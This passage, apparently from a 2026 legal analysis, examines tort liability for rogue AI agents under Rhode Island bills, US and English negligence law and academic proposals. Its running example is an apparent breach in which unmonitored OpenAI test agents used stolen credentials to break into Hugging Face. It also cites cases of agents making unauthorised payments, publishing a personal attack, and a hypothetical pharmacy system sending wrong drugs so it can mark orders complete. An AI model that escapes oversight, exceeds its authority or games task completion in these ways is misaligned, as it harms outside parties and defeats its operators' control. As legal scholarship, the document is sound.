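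The bill's next clause covers civil wrongs that also require a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. The court would presume that the AI system had the state of mind a person would have had if they had acted similarly in similar circumstances. Someone who uses stolen credentials to enter a company's servers almost certainly knows that they have no permission, so a court would presume the same of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. To rebut the presumption, the developer would have to persuade the jury with evidence, and raising a doubt would not be enough. The developer could not argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

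TechNet (2026), a network of about 100 technology companies, asked the House Judiciary Committee to remove this clause. It argued that AI systems have no intent or knowledge and only generate outputs from statistical patterns, so the clause is an unworkable legal fiction. The clause is a fiction, but it looks workable. Juries can't observe intent directly, so they usually infer it from what someone did, and under the clause they would do the same for software.

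The bill then gives developers two defences. The first applies when the developer proves that the system "satisfied the standard of care applicable to humans who perform the same function". A system that met this standard would not have behaved negligently in the first place, so the defence's importance lies in which kinds of liability it defeats. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025, H 5224), it defeated only the bill's own strict liability. In the 2026 version, it is an "absolute defense" that also defeats liability under the common law and existing statutes.

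That change could leave some victims worse off. Suppose a self-driving car brakes as well as a careful human, but a cheap software fix would have made it brake much better. Today an injured pedestrian might argue that the car's design was defective. Under H 8052, the developer could apparently defeat that claim by showing that the car met the human standard. TechNet called both defences narrow, but it seems to have overlooked how much this one could help its members.

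The second defence covers a "capabilities failure", in which the system falls short of what the user intended or reasonably expected, but in a way that would not be a wrong if a human did it. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to repair its website before a sale, and the agent can't find the fault. The shop loses a day's orders, but the developer has a defence because a person who tried sensibly and failed would have done nothing wrong. The developer would have no such defence if the agent deleted the customer database to make the error messages stop.

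Capabilities failure is narrower than malfunction. An engineer would call it a malfunction if a self-driving car misread a stop sign and failed to stop, but a human driver who failed to stop would probably be negligent, so the defence would fail. The bill therefore covers much ordinary bad performance as well as rogue conduct. TechNet objected that the line would be hard to draw and would produce litigation, which is probably right for skilled work. If a system misses a tumour on a scan, the parties would need experts to say whether a competent radiologist could have missed it too, though patients who sue human radiologists have the same problem.

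The 2026 bill also has a drafting error. The 2025 version applied only to "covered models", which it defined mainly by the amount of computing power used to train them. The 2026 version drops that definition, but both of its defences still refer to covered models. A court would probably read the term to mean any AI system, but a claimant could argue that the defences protect nobody.

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
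|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million, and certain models built from them | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | People other than the user | Anyone injured |
| What rules out the developer's strict liability | The user or an intermediary intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | The user or an intermediary intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
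| What the two defences defeat | The bill's strict liability | All liability, including under existing law |

The July breach shows another oddity, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If OpenAI's staff were negligent in running the test, that negligence would rule out strict liability under H 8052, and Hugging Face would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. If the staff took reasonable care, OpenAI would be strictly liable, because the agents' conduct would be a crime if a human did it and neither defence fits. Hugging Face would therefore have a claim either way, but it would have to argue both that the staff were negligent and that they were not, until the court decided which was true.

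None of these bills became law. On March 26, 2026, the House committee recommended holding H 8052 for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), and the bill apparently went no further. FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) and BillTrack50 record the same outcome for the 2025 House and Senate versions.

### Tasks without a human standard

TechNet's most important objection is that there is no "clear or established" human standard of care for the whole range of a general-purpose model's possible uses. The same model can write a contract, diagnose a rash and book a flight. This objection applies to any human benchmark, whether or not the bill becomes law.

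The sponsors had already described the comparison more narrowly in the General Assembly's 2025 announcement, which refers to the standard that applies to humans performing the same task. A court would look at what the model was doing when it caused the injury, so it would not need a single standard for everything a model can do. If the model was drafting a will, the court would compare it with a competent lawyer. Courts also judge people by what they were doing, so a doctor has to meet one standard at the hospital and another when driving home.

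This answers the objection for most of what AI systems do now, but some tasks have no human equivalent. Nobody reads a million messages an hour to look for fraud, so it is hard to say how many fraudulent ones a careful person would miss. The lack of a human comparison matters mostly when a system falls short in skill, and less when its conduct is rogue. The agents in the July breach worked as about 700 copies at once, which no human can do, but a careful person clearly wouldn't break into another company to cheat on a test.

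It is also unclear that developers would suffer where there really is no human standard. The victim has to show that a human who acted the same way would have committed a wrong, and without a standard that claim could fail before the developer needed a defence.

Another argument is that the law should wait. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas thinks that norms for AI are too new for existing tort law to be reliable. Weil (2025), a law professor at Touro University who supported the 2025 Rhode Island bills, replied to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. A human benchmark avoids part of Frazier's problem, because the norms for drivers, doctors and accountants are old. Rose (2026), who submitted testimony for H 8052 as a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy, thought instead that a new technology with substantial risks to people needed accountability in court more than protection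 from it.

### Other machines as the benchmark

Diamantis (2025) argues in *Reasonable AI* that holding AI to the standard of a careful human sets "too low of a bar", because AI can and should outperform people on many tasks. Under that standard, liability would give a developer no reason to improve a system that is already as good as a careful human.

Abbott would begin with the human benchmark and later replace it with a machine. His argument starts from three accidents with a crane:

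- The human operator misjudges the location and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The operator is liable in negligence.
- The crane tips over while the operator is using it properly. The manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product.
- A computer operates the crane, misjudges the location and drops the frame on a passer-by.

Abbott says the law now treats the computer's mistake like the tipping crane, although it is much more like the human operator's mistake. A company that replaces a careful operator with an equally careful computer therefore takes on more liability, which discourages automation even when it would save lives.

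He proposes that a manufacturer should escape strict liability if it proves that its computer is safer on average than a person. The court would then ask whether the computer's act was negligent, regardless of how well the company had designed it. If it was, the manufacturer and the other companies in the supply chain would pay. Strict liability would return if real accident figures were much worse than the manufacturer had predicted.

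Abbott accepts that this would weaken the incentive to make safe machines even safer. He defends it with an example in which getting people to switch to the machine prevents far more deaths than improving it. Suppose a human driver kills one person per 100 million miles and a computer kills one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, the human causes 100 deaths and the computer 10, for a total of 110. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total only to 101, while replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer reduces it to 20.

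Abbott would make the "reasonable computer" the standard for humans as well, once computers are safer than people and practical to use. He imagines a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles per hour. If an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet, a human driver who hits the child would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. He would make exceptions for people who had no practical alternative, for instance because the automated car was unavailable or far too expensive. Eventually courts would compare machines with each other, so a self-driving Audi might have to match the stopping distance of a self-driving Volvo.

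This works well for stopping distances, which anyone can measure, but it is harder to apply to AI agents. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary, the average or the safest technology, and the choice could decide a case. If agents from several companies share a tendency to cheat, as METR's incidents suggest, a benchmark based on the typical agent might excuse it. Courts can, however, hold that a whole profession's practice is too lax. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which Abbott cites, the Supreme Court of Washington held ophthalmologists liable for not running a simple glaucoma test, although the profession's standard did not require it. A court that does this needs another basis for deciding what is reasonable, and the obvious one is what a careful person would do.

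### Accident rates and individual mistakes

Diamantis would consider an AI system negligent if it causes injury more often than humans and AI systems combined do when engaged in the same type of conduct. For cars, the measure would be accidents per mile. He includes both humans and machines in the benchmark partly because many fields have too few AI systems to compare with each other.

The standard would rise as machines improved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have 4 accidents per million miles and self-driving cars have 2. When self-driving cars cover 10% of all miles, the combined rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. When they cover 90%, it is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. A new model with 3 accidents per million miles would therefore pass the test when self-driving cars cover 10% of miles but fail it when they cover 90%.

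Using an average as the benchmark has some awkward effects, though. However safe machines become, some will be worse than average unless they are all equally safe. Liability also changes abruptly at the benchmark, because a company whose system has slightly fewer accidents pays for none of them, while a company whose system has slightly more pays for all of them. When asked in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that there would be no liability if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as the AI produced fewer accidents than the baseline.

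So a test based on rates can give the opposite result to a test based on the individual act. This is clearest with a system that makes fewer mistakes than people but makes one that no person would. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses both human pharmacists and an AI system to fill prescriptions. When the right drug is out of stock, the AI system occasionally sends an unrelated drug so it can mark the order as complete. Nobody asked for this and the chain's rules forbid it, so it is rogue conduct. The numbers below are invented.

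| Injuries per million prescriptions | Human pharmacists | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two drugs with similar names | 200 | 40 |
| Sending an unrelated drug because the right one is out of stock | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 50 |

Maya needs antibiotics that are out of stock, and the pharmacy chain's AI system sends her blood-pressure tablets instead. She faints and breaks her wrist. If the court judges the individual act, she wins easily, because no careful pharmacist would have sent those tablets. She loses under Diamantis's test, which compares the system's injury rate with the combined rate for humans and the system. If humans fill four million prescriptions and cause 800 injuries, while the system fills one million and causes 50, the combined rate is (800 + 50) ÷ 5 = 170 injuries per million prescriptions. The system's rate is 50, so the chain owes nothing to Maya or to anyone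 else the system injures.

The results can also be reversed. Imagine a worse system that causes 300 injuries per million prescriptions, all by confusing similar names, as a careful pharmacist might occasionally do. A court that looked at each mistake alone might excuse every one. The combined rate would be (800 + 300) ÷ 5 = 220, so under the rate test the chain would pay for all 300. An advantage of using rates is that they can reveal a dangerous system whose mistakes look excusable one at a time.

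The main argument against letting Maya win is that it might discourage the chain from using the safer system. Whether it would depends on how often courts hold human pharmacists liable. If courts find one in four of the similar-name mistakes careless, whoever makes them, the chain pays for 50 injuries per million with human pharmacists and 20 with the AI system (10 from similar-name mistakes and the 10 strange ones), so it still has a good reason to switch. If courts find only one in 50 careless, the chain pays for 4 injuries with humans and about 11 with the system, so it might keep the humans even though they injure four times as many people. The chain pays for the same number either way if courts find one in 16 careless. The worry is legitimate, but on these numbers it matters only if courts are very forgiving of human mistakes.

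A drawback of letting Maya lose is that liability gives the chain no reason to fix the out-of-stock fault while the system stays below the benchmark, even if one extra check would prevent all ten injuries.

Abbott's proposal works better in Maya's case because it uses the overall accident rate to choose the liability rule and the specific act to decide whether the manufacturer is liable under it. He imagines self-driving cars that have fewer collisions overall than human drivers but more collisions with white cars. The overall record would move the manufacturer from strict liability to negligence, even in a case about a white car. The court would then look at what the computer did, and Abbott expects the manufacturer to be liable where its computer does worse than a person. Maya would win, and the pharmacy's suppliers would still benefit from the negligence rule for most of the other injuries.

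Rates are an especially poor guide to rogue conduct. They are useful only when there are many similar events, and it is hard to say whether the July breach should be counted against all security tests, all tasks that OpenAI's agents performed that month, or all break-ins. A simple count also gives small and enormous injuries the same weight. Abbott notices this problem and assumes that collisions with white cars are no more harmful than others. AI agents could prevent thousands of small errors at a company and then cause one loss that outweighs them all, so a similar assumption would be unsafe for them.

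### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a benchmark with a similar name that works quite differently. Under the "Reasonable Agent" standard, a court would check whether the developer had built certain safeguards into the system. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. When two people cook a meal, each one's plan fits the other's, they adjust to each other as they go, and both know what they are trying to do. Yao argues that AI agents only appear to cooperate like this, and that users trust them too much as a result. The safeguards are supposed to make up for what is missing:

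- Before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible, costly or affects third parties, the agent has to describe what it plans to do and get confirmation.
- When it gives advice that someone might rely on, the interface has to show sources and signs of uncertainty.
- During long tasks, the system has to check periodically that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
- The developer or deployer has to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

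Yao tests the standard on four cases drawn from news reports, court documents and a software maintainer's own account. The companion-chatbot case is a scenario based on allegations in lawsuits against Character Technologies.

| Case | What happened | Missing safeguard | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | A user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos; overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000 | Confirmation before a large payment | Developer, tool provider or deployer, with a share for the user if they knowingly gave it blanket authority to pay |
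| *Mata v. Avianca* | Lawyers filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | Sources and signs of uncertainty | The lawyers if the interface had warned them; possibly the developer if it had hidden the uncertainty |
| Companion chatbot | A chatbot drifted into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves | Checks on where the conversation was going | The developer |
| "Hit piece" | A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its contribution was rejected | Human review before publication, and checks along the way | Depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave it; the developer or deployer may bear most of the liability |

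The logs matter because Yao wants courts to find the exact step that caused the harm and determine how it relates to the user's request. In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a bad way to pursue something the user wanted. The companion chatbot had stopped pursuing the user's goals altogether, which Yao compares to an employee who abandons work for a "frolic" of their own. Most of the July breach resembles the Davos case, since a chain of steps connects OpenAI's test to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that stopped working on their tasks to gather credentials for the "collective" are more like the chatbot.

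Yao argues that judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise to decide whether an AI system's output was reasonable, and that it is easier to check whether a safeguard exists. This seems overstated. The jury in Nilsson's case would have needed to understand a lane change, whereas a jury deciding whether an agent's uncertainty warnings were adequate might need several experts. An agent could also have all four safeguards and still do something that no careful person would do. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading, and nobody has yet tested whether the safeguards reduce harm.

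The safeguards are more useful as evidence about OpenAI. In July, its agents needed no human approval before attacking an outside company, OpenAI was not monitoring their written reasoning, and some activity logs are missing. Yao would allow a court to hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging, so Hugging Face would not necessarily lose a point because the record was missing.

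## The care required of developers, deployers and users

No US or English court is known to have adopted any of the proposals for judging an AI agent's own conduct. Someone harmed by an agent therefore usually has to show that a person or company was careless. The claimant might argue that OpenAI should have monitored its test, or that Maya's pharmacy should have checked the system's substitutions. The court then has to decide how much care was enough.

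### The Learned Hand comparison

The best-known method for deciding how much care is required comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour, ran against a tanker and sank. The employee in charge had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

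Courts rarely do the calculation in the formula. US judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. The formula still helps show which facts matter most.

Suppose a security firm tests how well an AI agent can break into computer systems by running it for a week with some of its usual safeguards turned off. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the loss will be $5 million if the agent escapes and breaks into another company's systems. Automatic alerts would halve the risk. Having someone on shift day and night, with the power to stop the run, would remove four-fifths of the remaining risk, and adding a second person would halve what was left.

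| Precaution, added in this order | Cost (B) | Loss avoided if the initial risk is 0.5% | Loss avoided if it is 2% | Loss avoided if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts | $5,000 | $12,500 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| One person on shift | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| A second person | $30,000 | $1,250 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

P is the amount by which each precaution reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 2%, the alerts cost $5,000 and reduce it to 1%, which avoids an expected loss of 1% × $5 million = $50,000. The first person costs $30,000 and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.2%, which avoids an expected loss of $40,000. The second person costs more than the expected loss they would avoid. The firm would therefore be careless to leave out the alerts or the first person, but not the second person. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the firm needs only the alerts, and if it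 is 20%, the firm needs all three precautions.

The firm knows its costs and can make a decent guess at the loss, but nobody can measure P well. Car insurers have records of millions of journeys, whereas this firm is testing a new model in a new way, perhaps once. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the risk was 0.5% or 20%. The jurors will also know that the agent escaped, which may tempt them to think the escape was always likely.

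A firm's own record of near misses is often the best evidence of the probability of harm (P). After the warning signs of May, June and early July, a reasonable company would have put the risk much higher when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests than in early May. The burden of taking precautions (B) also looks small, because OpenAI could apparently have used its existing monitoring tools without spoiling the test.

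A company can also keep P, the probability of harm, vague by not investigating the risks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* warns that liability discourages developers from testing for dangers and disclosing them, because a record of known risks helps claimants and can expose the company to punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish). Ignorance is not a good defence in principle, since a court considers what a reasonable developer would have known, but a claimant has much less evidence to show a jury if the developer never tested for the danger.

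### Harm that remains after reasonable care

If the initial risk is 2% and the security firm takes both worthwhile precautions, the agent will still break into another company in about one run out of 500. If firms across the industry run 500 such tests a year, they can expect about one $5 million break-in a year even if nobody is careless. The victim can't recover that loss in negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers this a flaw in the current rules and would prefer to spread such losses across society.

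Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, raised a similar doubt in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* in October 2026. Hawthorne thinks companies and users must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Other activities also cause uncompensated accidents. Careful drivers, for example, sometimes kill people. One difference is that most people at risk from other drivers also drive or ride in cars, so they benefit from the activity that endangers them, while a company that an escaped agent attacks may have gained nothing from the test.

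Weil, who supported the Rhode Island bills, takes the objection further. Some harmful behaviour may emerge in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent. In those cases, he argues, a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken, so a negligence claim fails.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replies that releasing the model at all can be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. The House of Lords found for the club because the risk was so small, but Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played somewhere without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan found no case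 in which an AI developer had argued that its system's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers had all said they took reasonable precautions.

As Ramakrishnan says, negligence can cover the decision to go ahead. This answers Weil's worry about uncompensated victims when nobody should have released the model, but not when the decision was reasonable. The security firm's test costs $35,000 in precautions and leaves an expected loss of $10,000. If the test produces information worth $1 million, running it is reasonable, and the company that the agent breaks into gets no compensation.

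Ramakrishnan accepts that some harm will go uncompensated because he thinks requiring compensation for all of it would suppress useful services. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often, because it pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Under negligence, it pays only if providing the information was unjustified.

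He also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when the possible harm exceeds their assets. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes, whose costs and effects are in the first three columns below. The last two columns follow from his figures, given that the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

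| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss if always liable | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a self-interested developer would choose the basic programme, which has the lowest total cost. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it knew courts would accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and face no liability.

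But the Hand comparison requires the comprehensive programme. Moving to it from the advanced programme costs another $150 million and avoids an expected $800 million of harm to everyone (0.4% × $200 billion). If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence therefore beats strict liability only if courts accept less than the comprehensive programme, or if the developer thinks the advanced programme might satisfy a jury. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that liability is not enough and that governments urgently need to regulate frontier developers before harm occurs.

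### Custom, published standards and a firm's own rules

Since the parties can rarely prove P, they argue about what other careful firms do. Hand addressed this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings, and few tug companies supplied one. Hand held the owners liable anyway, much as the court in *Helling v. Carey* later did with the ophthalmologists. Following custom is evidence of care, but not a complete defence.

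*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) would make this kind of evidence central, because it argues that courts should examine the people who build AI systems more than the systems themselves. A court would consider how carefully they designed, tested, deployed and maintained the model. It would expect an engineer to know commonly used techniques, but not to adopt research that few others had put into practice. In OpenAI's case, a court could examine the on-call staff's advice in June that a suspicious run need not stop. It should also look beyond those employees, because the company's failure to connect the warnings of May, June and July may be due more to its organisation than to any one engineer.

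Choi considers two standards for these engineers. Under the ordinary standard, a court asks what they should have done. Under "customary care", which courts traditionally apply to doctors and lawyers, the court asks whether they followed an established practice, even if other experts strongly disagree with it. He thinks customary care is arguably the better fit, because AI methods change quickly and a single standard would be hard to agree on.

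Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they face similar commercial pressures. If loose containment were common, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest it might be, a custom-based standard might excuse it. Choi would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices, and a jury might well decide that running unmonitored agents with a record of escaping is one of them, though it would then be judging what is reasonable rather than what is customary.

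Published standards could make this easier, but the early ones are vague. Choi's example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. It recommends safety, fairness and other broad aims, leaves the thresholds to "human judgment", and states that experts don't agree on how to measure them, so it would be hard to show that anyone had breached it. A precise standard would be more useful to both sides, because breaking it would suggest carelessness and following it would be persuasive evidence of care, though not proof.

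A company's own rules are often more precise. Suppose the café has a written rule that staff mop only after closing, and someone mops at lunchtime. The rule shows that the owner knew about the danger and had an easy way to avoid it. US courts generally treat such a rule as evidence and not as the legal standard, since companies would otherwise have a reason to write weak rules or none. Claimants will have more AI safety policies to quote now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs.

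Ramakrishnan would go further, arguing that courts could use developers' promises to governments as one reason to recognise new duties of care. Several developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A claimant who sues over a broken promise usually has to show that they relied on it, which someone injured by an AI agent rarely could. Ramakrishnan answers that governments relied on the commitments on the public's behalf, and might have regulated sooner without them. The argument is inventive, but a developer could reply that everyone involved called the commitments voluntary.

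### Deployers and users

Herbosch divides the required care between developers and deployers, a term he uses broadly enough to include many users. Developers have to make the system reasonably reliable and explain how to use it safely. For a tool that reads medical scans, this means deciding which errors matter most. A false alarm usually leads to another appointment, whereas a missed tumour can kill, so the loss (L) is much larger and the developer should put more effort into avoiding missed tumours. At some point, the burden of more testing outweighs the harm it would prevent.

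Deployers have to choose an agent that suits the task and supervise it sensibly. Herbosch thinks deployers who know more should have to take more care. A radiologist who has read clear warnings about a scanning tool can check its results, so Herbosch would hold that radiologist to a standard close to strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. A passenger in a self-driving car usually can't assess the software or take over in time, so the only real decision may be whether to get in.

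The same reasoning applies to ordinary users. Andrew could have taken a few seconds to tell his agent to ask before changing a booking. But the likely loss was one place in a gym queue, and he may have had no reason to expect the agent to cheat. By contrast, a shop owner who gives an agent permission to delete customer records risks a large loss. Backups are inexpensive, so failing to make one looks careless even if the owner knows nothing about AI.

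Herbosch believes that existing law needs only targeted changes, mostly because AI resembles other complicated products and medical treatments. He suggests compulsory insurance where a system's benefits spread well beyond its users, and stricter treatment of developers whose training data is poor. But he was writing in 2025 about systems limited to specific tasks, and he acknowledged that his analysis might change as agents became more autonomous. The July agents were supposed to do one specific task but ended up inside another company's systems, so his view that targeted changes are enough looks less secure for agents of that kind.

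### The UKJT and the knife maker

In England, a company's place in the supply chain may determine whether it owed the claimant a duty of care. The UKJT's Legal Statement distinguishes narrow applications from general-purpose models. The developer of a tool for reading chest scans knows roughly who will use it and which patients could be harmed, so a duty is easier to establish. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, let alone everyone they might affect. The UKJT compares this developer with a knife maker, who is not normally liable when a buyer stabs someone.

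The comparison with a knife works well for misuse. If someone asks a model for help with a burglary, there is a human wrongdoer, and it would be odd to hold the developer responsible for every crime in which its model played some part. The comparison works much less well for rogue conduct, because a knife does nothing until a person uses it, and in July nobody filled that role.

Control is another difference. A knife maker has no influence over a knife after selling it, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it, change it or switch it off. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is much closer to the knife maker. Buyers also know what a knife can do to them, while what OpenAI's agents did surprised even OpenAI.

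The UKJT also considers liability for creating a "source of danger", which seems a better fit. English courts generally don't hold people liable for harm that someone else causes, but they make an exception for anyone who carelessly creates a danger that others may set off. In *Haynes v. Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a police officer was injured while stopping them. The court held the van's owners liable.

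The exception for dangers that a third party sets off has limits. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema, and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The owners were not liable, because they had no reason to expect a fire and an empty cinema is not especially dangerous. A claimant would have to persuade the court that an AI agent is more like the horses in *Haynes v. Harwood* (1935), which were left unattended in a busy street and bolted when a boy threw a stone at them. That would be hard for a chatbot that summarises emails, but fairly easy for agents that a company has told to practise breaking into computers, with their safeguards turned off. Those agents could cause harm even without a third party provoking them.

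Once there is a duty of care, the quality of human oversight helps determine whether it was breached. Reasonable oversight does not always require a person to check everything. The July agents averaged one recorded action every 22 seconds, day and night. Herbosch notes that people are bad at sustained attention and start to ignore warnings when they see too many. For a fast agent, careful oversight probably means automatic alerts and a person who can stop the run quickly.

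### Financial losses and proof

A developer can be careless and still owe nothing if the law does not protect the victim from the kind of loss they suffered. Courts in both countries readily allow negligence claims for injuries and damaged property. They are much more reluctant when the loss is purely financial, partly because one mistake can cost a huge number of people money. An exception usually requires a special relationship, such as that between an adviser and a client.

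This could have been a serious obstacle for Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without causing tangible damage, but forces the company to spend money investigating the threat and protecting itself. He concludes that existing US tort law would not help the company. Hugging Face might argue that compromised servers are damaged property, but the cost of investigating the attack and replacing credentials looks more like pure financial loss. Choi is somewhat more optimistic, since a minority of US courts allow such claims when the losses are easy to identify, and some have made an exception for data breaches. In many data-breach cases, however, people sue a company they had trusted with their data, and Hugging Face had not entrusted its servers to OpenAI's agents.

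Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill this gap by borrowing from other areas of law. Developers would have a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be fraud, or another serious deliberate wrong, if a human did it. A developer would be liable only if it was careless, which the Rhode Island bills don't require. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who defrauded an outsider. To cover an internal test such as OpenAI's, a court would have to extend the duty beyond release, which seems sensible, since a break-in can do the same harm whether or not the agent has been released.

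Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. Courts already let juries infer it from some accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who didn't have to explain what had gone wrong inside because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people are careful. Ramakrishnan suggests similar treatment for a "behavioral malfunction", such as an AI agent committing what would be a crime if a human did it. The claimant could then take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness, and the developer could still win by showing that it had been careful.

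This would help claimants, who may struggle to find experts without ties to the industry. The comparison with the barrel is imperfect, because people know from long experience that careful warehouses do not usually drop barrels, but nobody yet knows how often a carefully run AI agent goes rogue. If agents go rogue fairly often despite good precautions, the inference of carelessness is weaker, and the rule starts to resemble strict liability.

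### The Senate's proposed "duty of care"

In September 2026, US senators discussed putting a duty of care for AI developers into federal law. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. They were also considering letting the government block unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

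According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and to send government auditors to test their products. The duty in a negligence case, by contrast, usually matters only after someone has suffered harm. Audits could also weaken a developer's incentive not to investigate its own models. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", so a government department, instead of a jury, would have to estimate P.

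The proposal probably would not have covered something like the July breach. Cruz said he had biological or nuclear risks in mind, and neither report mentions a right for victims to sue. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Because negligence is mostly state law, a federal "duty of care" might even have left some victims with fewer claims, depending on its wording.

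Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on September 11 that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, although their bill was still the most likely route to federal action that year. President Trump then said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign it. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November 3 election. It is also unclear whether the talks have resumed since.

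## Foreseeability and causation when nobody asked for the act

To recover damages, a claimant who proves that a company was careless must also show that a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of this general kind, and that the carelessness caused it. Rogue conduct makes both harder to show, because the company can argue that nobody imagined the system would do such a thing, and that the system itself chose to do it.

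### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire about two days later and burned the wharf. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council held that the ship's operator was not liable for the fire. The operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence in that case nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

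The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire then brought their own case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), and won. The Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and that he had no good reason to run it. The court reached the opposite conclusion from the first case because these claimants had better evidence of what a competent ship's engineer would have known. Much of the argument about AI agents is likely to depend on similar evidence about what people in the industry knew.

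A claimant doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps into the shelter. The lamp fell down the hole, and paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The explosion was a freak event, but burns were an obvious risk of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so the House of Lords held that the boy could recover damages.

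The kind of harm isn't always easy to separate from the way it happens. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a vat of molten liquid. Everyone knew this might cause a splash, but nobody knew that the lid would react with the heat and make the vat erupt a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and the man it burned lost his case. It is hard to see why he lost when the boy won.

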